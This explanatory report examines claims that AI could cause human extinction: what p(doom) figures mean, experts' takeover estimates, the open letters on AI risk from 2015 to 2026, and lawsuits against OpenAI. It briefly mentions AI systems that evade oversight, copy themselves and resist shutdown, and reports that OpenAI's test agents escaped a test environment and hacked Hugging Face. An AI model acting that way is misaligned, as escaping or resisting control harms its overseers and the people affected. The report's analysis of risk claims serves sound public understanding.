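# Claims that AI could cause human extinction, in lawsuits, open letters and expert surveys

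## What does it mean to say that AI could cause human extinction?

Some AI researchers, company executives and campaigners believe that AI could one day kill every human being. Few of them mean the systems now on sale. Evan Hubinger leads work on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He said the risk from present models was low, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the smartest people. He expected it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

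Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* sorts the feared routes to extinction into two groups. People might use very powerful AI to make biological, chemical or other weapons, or they might lose control of a system that evades oversight, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. Academic versions of the argument go back more than twenty years. Since 2023 the claim has also appeared in open letters, lawsuits by private plaintiffs and enforcement actions by American states. People in these settings often use the same words to mean different things.

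### Extinction, existential catastrophe, catastrophic risk and p(doom)

Human extinction means that every human being dies. A pandemic that killed nine in ten people would not be extinction, though it would be the worst event in recorded history.

"Existential catastrophe" is a broader term than "extinction". Its usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity. The fuller definition, in his online text *Existential Risk*, includes both the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". His earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) distinguishes terminal harms from those that people can recover from or cope with. For a single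 person, his examples of terminal harm include a life sentence in prison as well as death. Similarly, if AI systems took permanent control of the world and kept everyone alive in a kind of captivity, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

Philosophers still disagree about exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to" and compares several definitions. She asks whether to judge a catastrophe by how history turns out or by how far humanity's prospects fall at the time. An AI takeover that people reversed a century later by sheer luck would be an existential catastrophe if judged by the fall in prospects, but not if judged by the outcome.

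Catastrophic risk means a risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties, that need not threaten the whole species. Legislators and companies each set their own thresholds for it. People easily move from this term to the stronger ones. For example, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from the lawsuit that four nonprofits brought against the leading AI companies in November 2026, first lists cyberattacks and bioweapons as "catastrophic risks" and in the next sentence turns to the death of every human being on the planet. The complaint also quotes Anthropic's registration statement, the document that a company files before it sells shares to the public, on a "catastrophic AI-related incident" whose costs might exceed what all insurers together could cover. An incident that costly could still leave nearly everyone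 alive.

The loosest term is p(doom), informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Many give no time frame. Axios lists estimates of 99.99 percent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and around 20 percent from Elon Musk, but they may have been answering different questions.

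### What "10 percent" can mean

A researcher who says "10 percent" might mean that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years, all things considered. Another researcher could give the same number for a different outcome or a different period, or make it conditional on some assumption.

By 10 percent, she might have meant the risk of a takeover, in which AI systems hold power and people cannot get it back. If she thinks half of all takeovers would end with everyone dead, her figure for extinction is 5 percent. Or she might have meant 10 percent *if* someone builds superhuman AI during the decade. If she gives that a 30 percent chance, and sees no danger otherwise, her overall figure is 3 percent. If she meant both, the figure is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.015, or 1.5 percent. But if she meant a 10 percent risk of extinction each year, the chance of getting through ten years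 is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 0.35, which leaves a risk of about 65 percent over the decade. These inputs are invented but not far-fetched, and with them the same 10 percent could mean a risk of extinction anywhere from 1.5 to 65 percent.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described the risk from AI differently on three occasions in autumn 2026. On 9 September he wrote of "a meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). In November he told an interviewer that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers pressed on without precautions that slowed them down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In a lecture that same month, he spoke of "something like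 a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

All of these figures concern AI takeover. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, and he would regard it as a disaster even if they didn't, but he did not offer his coin-flip estimate as a probability of extinction. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) warns that the two numbers differ in period and condition, but it states both more definitely than Christiano did. It turns "more like 10% than 1%" into a 10 percent chance, and it gives the coin-flip estimate a three-year period that Christiano had attached to his general statement that the risk was high.

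| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, in Hindustan Times | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | none stated |
| Christiano, in Patel | nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | next year | none stated |
| Christiano, in Patel | significantly more than 10% | AI takeover | next year | developers take no precautions that slow them much |
| Christiano, in Christiano and Wiblin | about 50% | AI takeover | none given with the figure | developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
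| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in Axios | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | none stated | none stated |

Nobody derived these numbers from data. Christiano told his audience that he knew of no quantitative model and no reference class, meaning a set of similar past events to count, and that any figure was someone's subjective opinion. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own range is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), software engineer Jake Gold objects that most listeners treat a percentage from Anthropic's head of alignment science as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

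Gold is right about the precision. A reader has nothing to check Hubinger's figure against, so it is reasonable to treat 10 percent and 15 percent as the same answer. But even a rough number rules out some possibilities. If Christiano had said only "high risk", a listener might have wondered whether he meant one in a thousand or one in two. By choosing 10 percent over 1 percent, he made clear how far his view is from that of someone who thinks the danger is negligible, and a critic can ask for his reasons.

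### Complaints, testimony, letters and surveys

Most readers meet these estimates second-hand, in documents that their authors wrote for some other purpose.

A complaint is the document that opens a civil lawsuit. In it, the plaintiff lists the facts it alleges, the laws it says the defendant broke, and the order or money it wants. Nobody has tested the facts at that stage. If the defendant asks for an early dismissal, the judge generally assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy, so a plaintiff who survives that step still has not proved anything about AI. The four nonprofits allege that the companies' warnings are "supported by science and independent experts in the field", a claim they have yet to prove.

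Quotations in a complaint need the same care. The nonprofits write that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, "announced" in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". A Hawaii resident who sued OpenAI in 2025 quoted the same remark in *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an essay published by Today Headline. His version keeps the words "sort of" before "lead", and he conceded that Altman was probably joking. A complaint can establish that the plaintiffs publicly committed themselves to a set of claims, often with footnotes that a reader can follow, but not how large the risk is.

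Expert testimony must meet stricter requirements. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that calls an expert must persuade the judge that the opinion probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. California's state judges can also exclude speculation. The other side may then cross-examine the witness and call its own experts. Such testimony can be very informative about a mechanism, such as how an AI agent got out of a test environment or why engineers failed to notice. A bare probability of extinction would be harder to get admitted, because the people who offer one describe it as a guess. A judge who admits an opinion decides only that the court may hear it, and each side picks witnesses whose opinions help its case.

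Organisers of open letters want signatures, so they look for wording that many people can accept. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a California nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or remedy. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent could sign it, as could someone who puts it at 50 percent. Such a letter is good evidence that well-informed people take a danger seriously enough to say so publicly, even though signing may have consequences for them. It is poor evidence of how likely they think the danger is, and no evidence about the views of people who did not sign or never heard of it.

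Surveys involve no public commitment, but they ask a fixed question. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI conferences, respondents answer privately and need not agree on wording with anyone else. The researchers can report the spread of answers as well as the median, and can give different respondents different wordings to measure how much the wording matters. The usual weakness is that people with strong views may be more likely to reply. Gold raises the deeper objection that skill at building AI systems is no proof of skill at predicting their effects on the world, and that averaging many guesses still produces a guess. A good survey shows what a defined group believes about a defined event, but not whether the group is right.

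### Court terms

A motion is a party's request for a ruling from the judge after the complaint. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a temporary one lasts only until the judge decides the case. An amicus ("friend of the court") brief is a written argument by a person or organisation that is not a party to the case. It is not evidence, and nobody cross-examines its author. An advisory jury gives a verdict on a question that the law leaves to the judge, who can accept or reject it.

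### Chronology, 2015 to November 2026

- June 2015: Altman makes his remark about the end of the world, half a year before he and others found OpenAI.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter that calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- May 2023: More than 1,000 technology leaders, Altman among them, sign the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, according to Today Headline.
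- 2025: The Hawaii resident asks a federal court to keep OpenAI from deploying ChatGPT in the state until the company demonstrates safety measures.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute publishes a statement that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
- 18 May 2026: A jury finds that Musk sued OpenAI too late over its turn to profit, and the judge accepts the verdict, as Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) recounts.
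- June 2026: Florida's attorney general sues OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.
- July 2026: AI agents that OpenAI was testing hack the company Hugging Face.
- July 2026: More than 1,300 staff at AI companies sign a letter on pacing AI development, as noted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.
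- 8 September 2026: The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic in protest; Hubinger publishes his estimate in response.
- September 2026: Florida files a motion to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.
- 14 October 2026: Eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI, each in their own state's courts, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*.
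- 12 November 2026: The four nonprofits ask a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, as told in Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.
- 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI for failing to keep its models secure, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

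## What do the open letters say, and why did people sign them?

The seven best-known open letters on the dangers of advanced AI appeared between January 2015 and July 2026. Three mention human extinction, and none gives a probability for it. Their requests range from more safety research to a ban on superintelligence. Campaigners and, more recently, plaintiffs in lawsuits quote the letters as expert opinion, so it matters what the signatories agreed to.

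### From research priorities to a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a mildly worded letter that endorses research on how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". People could sign it without believing that AI might kill anyone. The institute's page shows 11,251 signatures and an October date, but Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced the letter on the same site on 11 January.

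Eight years later, the Future of Life Institute asked for much more. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in March about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write safety protocols that made advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked for longer-term measures, including new regulators, watermarks for synthetic media, and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

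The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" does not contain the word "extinction". It presents the dangers as a series of questions, first about propaganda and the automation of jobs, then about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and losing control of civilisation, so someone who cared only about propaganda could sign it in good conscience.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with a few experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories first heard of it when asked to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The institute conceded there that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent", and that someone had maliciously added false names to an early version of the list. The total number of signatures is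 uncertain, since *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports more than 50,000 in the first two months, but the institute's page shows 31,810.

### The sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released in May 2023, is a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In the preamble, the organisers explain that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to show how many experts shared this concern. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed at launch. They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's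 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

The signatories assumed that AI poses some risk of extinction and said how high a priority reducing it should be, but they did not say how large the risk is. While promoting the statement, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, went further than the text the others had signed. He said AI "poses serious risks of human extinction", according to ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. The center has since given its page a stronger title, *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, but has kept the same sentence.

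The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war can be reasonable even if AI is less likely to cause a disaster than they are, because priorities also depend on how much is at stake. Even a 0.1 percent chance of extinction could justify the priority. About 8 billion people are alive today, so that chance amounts to 8 million expected deaths, without counting future generations.

### Letters from 2024 to 2026

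*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is the only letter whose signatories say in their own voice that AI might cause human extinction, and it has the fewest signatories. It lists risks ranging from entrenched inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed it, eleven of them from OpenAI and six of them anonymously. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous channel to boards, regulators and independent experts, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish staff who go public after other routes fail. They did not ask anyone to slow down. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and that many of the risks that worried them were legal.

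The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. It lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations, and says many experts expect it to become "increasingly difficult to exert meaningful human control", but it does not mention extinction. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. The organisers considered a message centred on extinction but decided against it because most of the heads of state and organisations would then have refused to sign. They saw loss of control as the step that comes before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, and found that policymakers understood it more easily.

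A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". It mentions extinction only in its introductory paragraph, at the end of a list of concerns others have raised, after economic obsolescence and lost freedoms. It has by far the most signatures of any of the letters. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported an early total of more than 50,000 and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign a letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right. By August 2026, the institute's list of letters showed 134,015 signatures. Anyone could sign, and at least 5,000 signatures came through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

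AI company staff published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Its central passages, reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warn that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing progress. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they asked for the ability to slow down, not for a pause, and that they disagree among themselves.

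The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) shows the motive for signing. In this dilemma, each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do, yet all would prefer that everyone slowed down. An engineer acting alone gains little by calling for restraint, but if staff at every large company call for it together, their employers can at least see that the wish is mutual.

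*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list by the programmer akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signatories from the letter's first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. Some signatories publicly explained why they signed. Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data* includes two of these explanations, neither of which mentions extinction. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, wrote of "unprecedented social and safety risks", and Kim Stachenfeld of Google thought it important to understand the consequences of technology that the industry is applying at massive scale.

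| Letter | The danger as worded | Request | Signatories | Place of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, research letter, January 2015 | "potential pitfalls" | research on safe and beneficial AI | 11,251 | absent |
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter, March 2023 | "loss of control of our civilization" | six-month pause in training beyond GPT-4 | 31,810 | absent |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | "the risk of extinction from AI" | make reducing it a global priority | more than 350 at launch | taken for granted as a risk, and ranked as a priority |
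| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, June 2024 | "potentially resulting in human extinction" | protection for staff who raise concerns | 13 | asserted as a possible outcome |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | "increasingly difficult to exert meaningful human control" | international agreement by the end of 2026 | more than 300 people, 90 organisations | absent |
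| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence statement, October 2025 | "even potential human extinction" | prohibition on superintelligence, with conditions for lifting it | 134,015 | among the concerns, not in the demand |
| "Pacing the Frontier", in thezvi, July 2026 | "beyond our ability to understand or control" | US support for tools to slow development | 1,324 | absent; the stated danger is loss of control |

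Two more appeals followed in September 2026. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to work together, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's site (2026). They called coordinated pacing "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

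### Why people signed the pause letter

In spring 2023 two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 responses (about 26 percent), 21 through conversations and the rest through a form. They wrote up the results for a course, without peer review, and admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias".

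The researchers did not count how many people signed because of extinction, and their forms had no question about it. The closest question asked whether accidentally misaligned AI worries people more than deliberately misused AI. They write that "a few" interviewees shared the letter's focus on existential risk, and that a large majority did not envision its apocalyptic scenario. If "a few" means five or fewer, that is at most about one in seven of the contributors, but the paper gives no exact number or percentage.

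Some interviewees also signed the letter without agreeing with it or reading all of it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Almost none of the interviewees expected a six-month pause to happen.

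Most people signed to draw attention to the issue. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act, and said that a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Vardi valued the letter because many technology leaders were saying publicly for the first time that AI is too important to leave to the free market.

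When the students asked signatories what worried them about AI, most talked about problems that were already happening or close, such as convincing falsehoods, phishing, people growing attached to chatbots, lost jobs, and the power of a few companies. Winfield was angry about the treatment of outsourced content moderators. Some feared much larger harms that fell short of extinction. Benjamin Rosman, who works on machine learning in Johannesburg, worried about toxic agents that "could kill large amounts of people", and said that with some technologies there may be only one chance to get things right.

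James Koppel, a software researcher, was the clearest exception. His main concern was existential risk, and he thought that nobody should develop systems more powerful than GPT-4 at all, which was the most drastic demand among the signatories. In his view, even a 1 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity was reason enough to stop.

These findings may not represent everyone who signed the letter, because the contributors were mostly people whom the institute had approached before publication, and tens of thousands of others signed later. The contributors also answered after weeks of public argument about the letter, when some may have wanted to distance themselves from its more alarming lines. The pause letter raised several worries that could have led people to sign, while the one-sentence statement of May 2023 focused on extinction. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning,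 talked to the students about propaganda, bad engineering habits and systems that pursue the wrong objective. A few weeks later he also signed the statement on extinction, which no one could have predicted from his interview alone.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from people whose work it cites. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models. The title refers to systems that string together plausible text without understanding it. The letter's first note cites the paper, among other research, to support the claim that AI "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to humanity.

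The four authors replied at the end of March 2023 that the letter stoked fear of imaginary digital minds and drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, large amounts of synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people. In their view, talk of uncontrollable minds also hides who is responsible, since people and corporations decide what to build and sell. They supported some of the letter's proposals that they had also made themselves, such as watermarking, and wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency and accountability.

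The Future of Life Institute answered the general criticism in its list of questions and answers. It wrote that discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers were "also deeply concerning", and that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. Hendrycks made the same argument two months later, saying that governments should deal with misuse and misinformation and "also" confront a possible threat to human existence.

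This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the institute doesn't care about present harms, but a weaker one to the four authors, whose complaint was about attention. Two real problems can still compete for newspaper coverage and legislators' time. Researchers have since run an experiment to test whether they do ("How have extinction claims changed public opinion and politics?").

In the interviews, many signatories were worried about the same harms that the four authors named, so the two camps were closer than their quarrel suggested. But Struckman and Kupiec observe that the press and the public largely treated signatories as one generic group of supporters. Someone who signed out of concern for content moderators could therefore be mistaken for someone who feared the end of the world, which is close to what the critics had complained about.

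### From a signature to a probability

Readers can't infer a signer's estimate of the risk from a signature without knowing the lowest probability at which that person would sign, and that threshold differs enormously between people. Koppel would stop development at 1 percent. Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, and Hinton, whose range is 10 to 20 percent, both signed the call for red lines. Some people with very high estimates don't sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that he hadn't signed the pause letter because it understated the problem and asked for too little.

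A signature on an open letter can be weak evidence of how likely the signer thinks extinction is. Suppose that 60 percent of researchers who put the risk at 1 percent would sign a given letter, as would 80 percent of those who put it at 20 percent. If a reader first thinks a particular researcher is equally likely to hold either view, learning that she signed should raise the probability that she holds the higher estimate from 50 percent to about 57 percent (0.8/1.4). These shares are invented, but the result will be similar whenever a letter is broad enough to appeal to both groups.

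Adding more names does not solve this, because a list of signatories doesn't show how many people were asked to sign. The 350 people who signed the statement on extinction might have been most of those the organisers asked, or a small minority.

Ghaffary notes in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that critics have often dismissed technology leaders' warnings as marketing for powerful products, or as a bid for regulation that suits the largest firms. That suspicion is more plausible when signers risk little, as OpenAI's employees did with "Pacing the Frontier", which the company itself endorsed in a statement that thezvi reprinted. In *A Right to Warn*, former employees wrote that some of them feared retaliation. Their signatures are better evidence of sincerity, but they don't show more precisely how likely extinction is.

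## How did courts treat extinction claims before anyone sued to halt the whole industry?

Between June 2023 and May 2026, lawyers raised the possibility of human extinction in several federal lawsuits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs sued over personal data, ChatGPT's presence in Hawaii, and money that Elon Musk had given to the company. No judge decided whether AI could kill everyone. The judges based their rulings on other matters, such as how a complaint was drafted and when Musk filed his suit.

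### The privacy class actions

On 28 June 2023, sixteen people who gave only their initials sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in San Francisco, hoping to represent millions of others. In P.M. v. OpenAI, they accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT on 300 billion words scraped from the internet, including personal information that people had not agreed to share (Xie and Poritz, 2023). P.M. was a software engineer who had posted photographs of his children on Instagram and answered technical questions on a programmers' forum. Another plaintiff, a six-year-old, talked to ChatGPT through a microphone.

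Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) contains fifteen legal claims, mostly about privacy, property and consumer protection, but its introduction is about AI's possible threat to humanity. The lawyers began with Stephen Hawking's warning that the creation of AI could be the last event in the history of civilisation. On the second page they accused OpenAI of disregarding "the potentially catastrophic risk to humanity", and quoted Sam Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world without the words "sort of". Two pages later they wrote that, according to experts, AI might "decide to eliminate the human species as a threat to its goals". They also cited a survey of AI researchers to compare the technology to a plane that could crash and kill everyone on board ("Do lawsuits and campaigns represent expert opinion accurately?").

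The lawyers turned to leaded petrol, thalidomide, asbestos and Agent Orange for precedents. These comparisons help show that companies can release dangerous products before anyone has dealt with the dangers. They are less useful as a guide to what a court can do about extinction, because people harmed by thalidomide or asbestos could eventually show a judge their injuries.

The sixteen plaintiffs' own injuries involved their data. This is clearest in their claim for failure to warn, which the law allows against manufacturers that don't tell customers about a product's hazards. In that claim, their lawyers called ChatGPT "unreasonably dangerous", but the dangers they described were the collection of private information and the spread of misinformation. A judge could have decided the claim without deciding whether AI could cause extinction.

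The larger danger mattered more to what the plaintiffs wanted the court to do. They asked for "a temporary freeze on commercial access to and commercial development of" OpenAI's products until the companies had completed "some or all" of a list of measures. These included an "AI Council" that would approve each use of the products in advance, a fund to pay people for their data, and safety features that would prevent the technology "from surpassing human intelligence and harming others". The lawyers did not explain in that list how engineers would build such features or how a judge would tell whether they worked. Because the companies had to complete only "some or all" of the measures, OpenAI could arguably have ended the freeze without adding the safety features.

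The extinction claim did bring the case publicity. Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Challenges OpenAI on Privacy* announced the suit as an attempt to "Prevent Existential Risks", and the trade press reported the extinction claim. Law360's case listing, *P.M. et al v. OpenAI LP et al* (2023), includes the headline "Privacy Suit Says AI Could 'Decide To Eliminate The Species'".

The plaintiffs dropped the suit on 15 September 2023, after eleven weeks, so Judge Trina Thompson never ruled on whether its claims were sound. Their two-page notice gave no reason, according to *Makers of ChatGPT Facing Lawsuit Over Alleged Theft of Consumer Data* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *First OpenAI Web-Scraping Class Action Voluntarily Dismissed* (2023) noted that they kept the right to refile. In early September, K&L Gates' law firm briefing *Recent Trends in Generative Artificial Intelligence Litigation in the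 United States* (2023) had already described courts as sceptical of rhetoric about AI ending the world.

In 2023 the same firm brought a similar class action, Cousart v. OpenAI, with Morgan & Morgan, a large personal-injury firm. On 24 May 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the 204-page complaint in a two-page order. Brittain (2024) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now* that the judge found so many "unnecessary and distracting allegations" in the complaint that he could hardly tell whether its legal claims were adequate. It discussed copyright for more than three pages, although it made no copyright claim. Chhabria wrote that the plaintiffs needed to understand that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting", and that the complaint contained "rhetoric and policy grievances that are not suitable for resolution by federal courts".

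Chhabria accepted that AI "may well give rise to grave concerns for society" in the same sentence that mentioned the town hall. Part of his objection was to the drafting, which the lawyers could fix, and he gave them 21 days to try, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Beat Proposed Class Action Over Web Scraping* (2024). Ryan Clarkson, the plaintiffs' lawyer, promised a new version with "precision and brevity". But the remark about policy grievances also concerned the job of a federal judge, and a shorter complaint would not resolve that objection.

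### The attempt to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii

Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer, spent two years trying to get AI safety bills through Hawaii's legislature. When they failed, he sued, representing himself. On 6 May 2025 he asked the federal court in Honolulu to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company had adequate safety measures in place.

Hunt relied heavily on what OpenAI and its leaders had said. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, his essay for *Scientific American*, he noted that Altman had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. OpenAI had also promised to spend 20 percent of its computing power on "superalignment", its research on how to control superintelligence. Hunt wrote that the company had since backed away from that promise and lost senior safety researchers. He said he wanted a pause rather than a permanent ban, to last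 until OpenAI did what it had said was necessary, including restoring the 20 percent.

This approach was shrewder than the privacy lawyers' because a judge could compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises without working out how likely extinction is. But breaking a public promise is not by itself a legal wrong, so Hunt still needed claims that the law recognises. He chose public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, and three claims about defective products and missing warnings. He added Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which requires the state to protect its natural resources. In July, he told the court that Hawaii's judges had already established the legal framework he needed, according to MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025).

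OpenAI argued that Hunt had no standing, meaning no sufficient injury of his own. It also argued that the regulation of AI is a political question, which federal judges don't decide because the Constitution leaves it to Congress or the president. Hunt replied in his essay that he was not comfortable leaving such decisions to "this president or this Congress", since they had done nothing to regulate AI. In court he also argued that states were free to regulate it because the Senate had removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a spending bill (MLex, *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments*, 2025).

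The first reply is weak, because saying that elected politicians have failed is a political complaint, which is roughly what OpenAI accused him of making. The argument about the Senate is better and supports the view that Hawaii may regulate AI, but a state's power to pass a law is different from a judge's power to act when the state hasn't passed one.

In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit on 17 September 2025 for lack of standing. The opinion quotes Hunt's complaint at length and emphasises its tentative wording: professional jobs "could" face disruption, AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and tourism faced "potential" disruption. The judge found these harms too speculative and too general. Hunt had not shown that they would affect him differently from other people in Hawaii, and his expertise in AI safety did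 not amount to an injury.

The judge also doubted that the order Hunt wanted would help, because other companies with comparable systems could keep operating in Hawaii if OpenAI had to leave. Hunt had compared his case to Massachusetts v. EPA, in which the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases even though the rules it wanted would only partly address the problem. The judge answered that Congress had authorised that kind of challenge by statute, but no such statute covered Hunt's. Later plaintiffs could reduce the risk that other companies would simply continue by suing several developers at once, as the four nonprofits did in November 2026.

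The word "extinction" does not appear in the opinion. The judge briefly mentioned that Hunt had described warnings from AI experts and OpenAI's leaders, then analysed jobs, tourism, language and misinformation. The judge took Hunt's factual allegations as true and still ruled against him, so the decision did not find that the warnings were false. The judge also remarked that OpenAI did not seem to dispute that AI carries certain risks.

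The opinion cites Cousart as a complaint "about AI's risks to humanity", which overstates the place of those risks in a suit over personal data. The judge in Cousart had objected to the complaint's excessive length, and sixteen months later another judge used that ruling as authority against a different kind of plaintiff.

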